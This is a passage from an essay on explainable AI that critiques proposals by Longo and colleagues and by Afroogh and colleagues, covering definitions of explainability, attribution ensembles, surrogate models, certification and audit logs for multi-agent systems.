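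In their manifesto, Longo and colleagues describe one camp that thinks defining terms like "explainability" is futile or unnecessary, and another that keeps proposing definitions. They side with the second camp and would ideally settle the terms "once and for all" by surveying how people use them, agreeing on criteria for a good definition and judging the proposals. Páez, a coauthor of the manifesto, takes nearly the opposite view of the word "explanation" in his own paper from the same year. A manifesto with 19 authors is bound to contain some compromises, so his name on it is weak evidence that he has changed his mind.

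Longo and colleagues also suggest treating explainability as psychologists treat intelligence, by breaking it into parts that researchers can model and measure separately. Work could then begin before anyone agrees on a final definition. But people who do well on one part of an intelligence test tend to do well on the others, which is a large part of the case for treating intelligence as one thing. The parts of explainability may not correlate in this way. In the insulin experiment, how well people felt they understood the system had almost no correlation with how well they predicted its advice. If further studies find the same pattern, "explainability" would name several things that need separate scores.

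In the manifesto, Longo and colleagues propose dealing with the weaknesses of attribution methods by combining several methods, which could "negotiate" and converge on a majority view. This might reduce random errors if the methods all estimated the same quantity. But in the microphone example, the methods gave the rear recording different numbers because they measured different quantities, and neither a vote nor an average would be a better estimate of any of them.

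### Moving beyond XAI

Afroogh and colleagues, a team of 49 researchers, argue in their 2026 paper that the field should stop looking for a better foundation. Their criticism is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It applies to post-hoc explanations intended to give end users the right amount of trust in complex models, not to readable models or tools that help developers find bugs.

As part of their case, they cite a study of 457 clinicians in which a biased AI system that came with explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The study shows that the explanations failed to protect the clinicians from the bias, but not that the explanations caused the drop in accuracy, because a biased system can mislead people without explaining anything.

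They also claim that using proxy models, their term for surrogates, is paradoxical. Like Rudin, they argue that a completely faithful proxy would show that the original was never a black box. They add that if the proxy is incomplete or unfaithful, people need a third model to explain how it relates to the original. The same problem arises for the third model, and so on.

Neither half of this argument works. A perfect proxy might make the original model unnecessary, but somebody had to find the proxy first, and a method isn't self-defeating because it is no longer needed once it has worked. With an imperfect proxy, people need to know where it goes wrong. Sometimes one sentence is enough to tell them, so the proxy doesn't need another model to explain it. For a large model, the list of failures may be too long to read, which is a serious practical problem but not a paradox.

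Afroogh and colleagues would replace XAI with four kinds of work:

- In "interactive AI", experts test a system's outputs against established knowledge and real results, and certify the system if it performs well.
- "AI epistemology" would set standards for when an AI system's output counts as scientific knowledge.
- "User-sensible AI" would give each group of users suitable guidance, often through a professional they already trust.
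- "Model-centered interpretability" would let developers study a model's internals without claiming to explain the world.

Certification is the most important of these for end users. Afroogh and colleagues compare it to the painkiller acetaminophen, which patients take safely because clinical trials showed that it works, although scientists still don't fully understand how. They consider the objection that experts could check explanations instead, which would improve XAI without abandoning it. They reply that an expert who endorses an unfaithful explanation only makes the misinformation more credible. That is true of an expert who merely finds the explanation plausible, but one with access to the model could run the model and discover that the explanation is wrong.

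The comparison with medicine works best when people can observe the results. A lender learns whether the applicants it approved repay, but never whether those it refused would have. An expert could therefore certify a lending model's record on approved loans and still know little about its mistakes in refusing people. Certification also doesn't help refused applicants work out what to object to, and Vredenburgh argues for a right to an explanation because it would give people that help.

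Accurate outputs don't guarantee that people will use a system, either. Afroogh and colleagues cite Kuro, which was 90% accurate but attracted only 10% of its intended users, to show that better explanation technology wouldn't be enough if developers neglect social factors. Their own proposal could face the same problem, because certifying Kuro's accuracy would not necessarily have made anyone use it.

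Their argument is strongest for systems in which several language models work together, call other software and decide the order of their own actions. An explanation of one model's output reveals little about a mistake caused by how the models interacted. For these systems, Afroogh and colleagues recommend tamper-resistant records of every action and rules that software enforces while the models run. Investigators would need such records after an accident. But a complete record of thousands of actions has the same problem as a complete list of a network's weights, and someone would still have to pick out the few actions that explain what went wrong.
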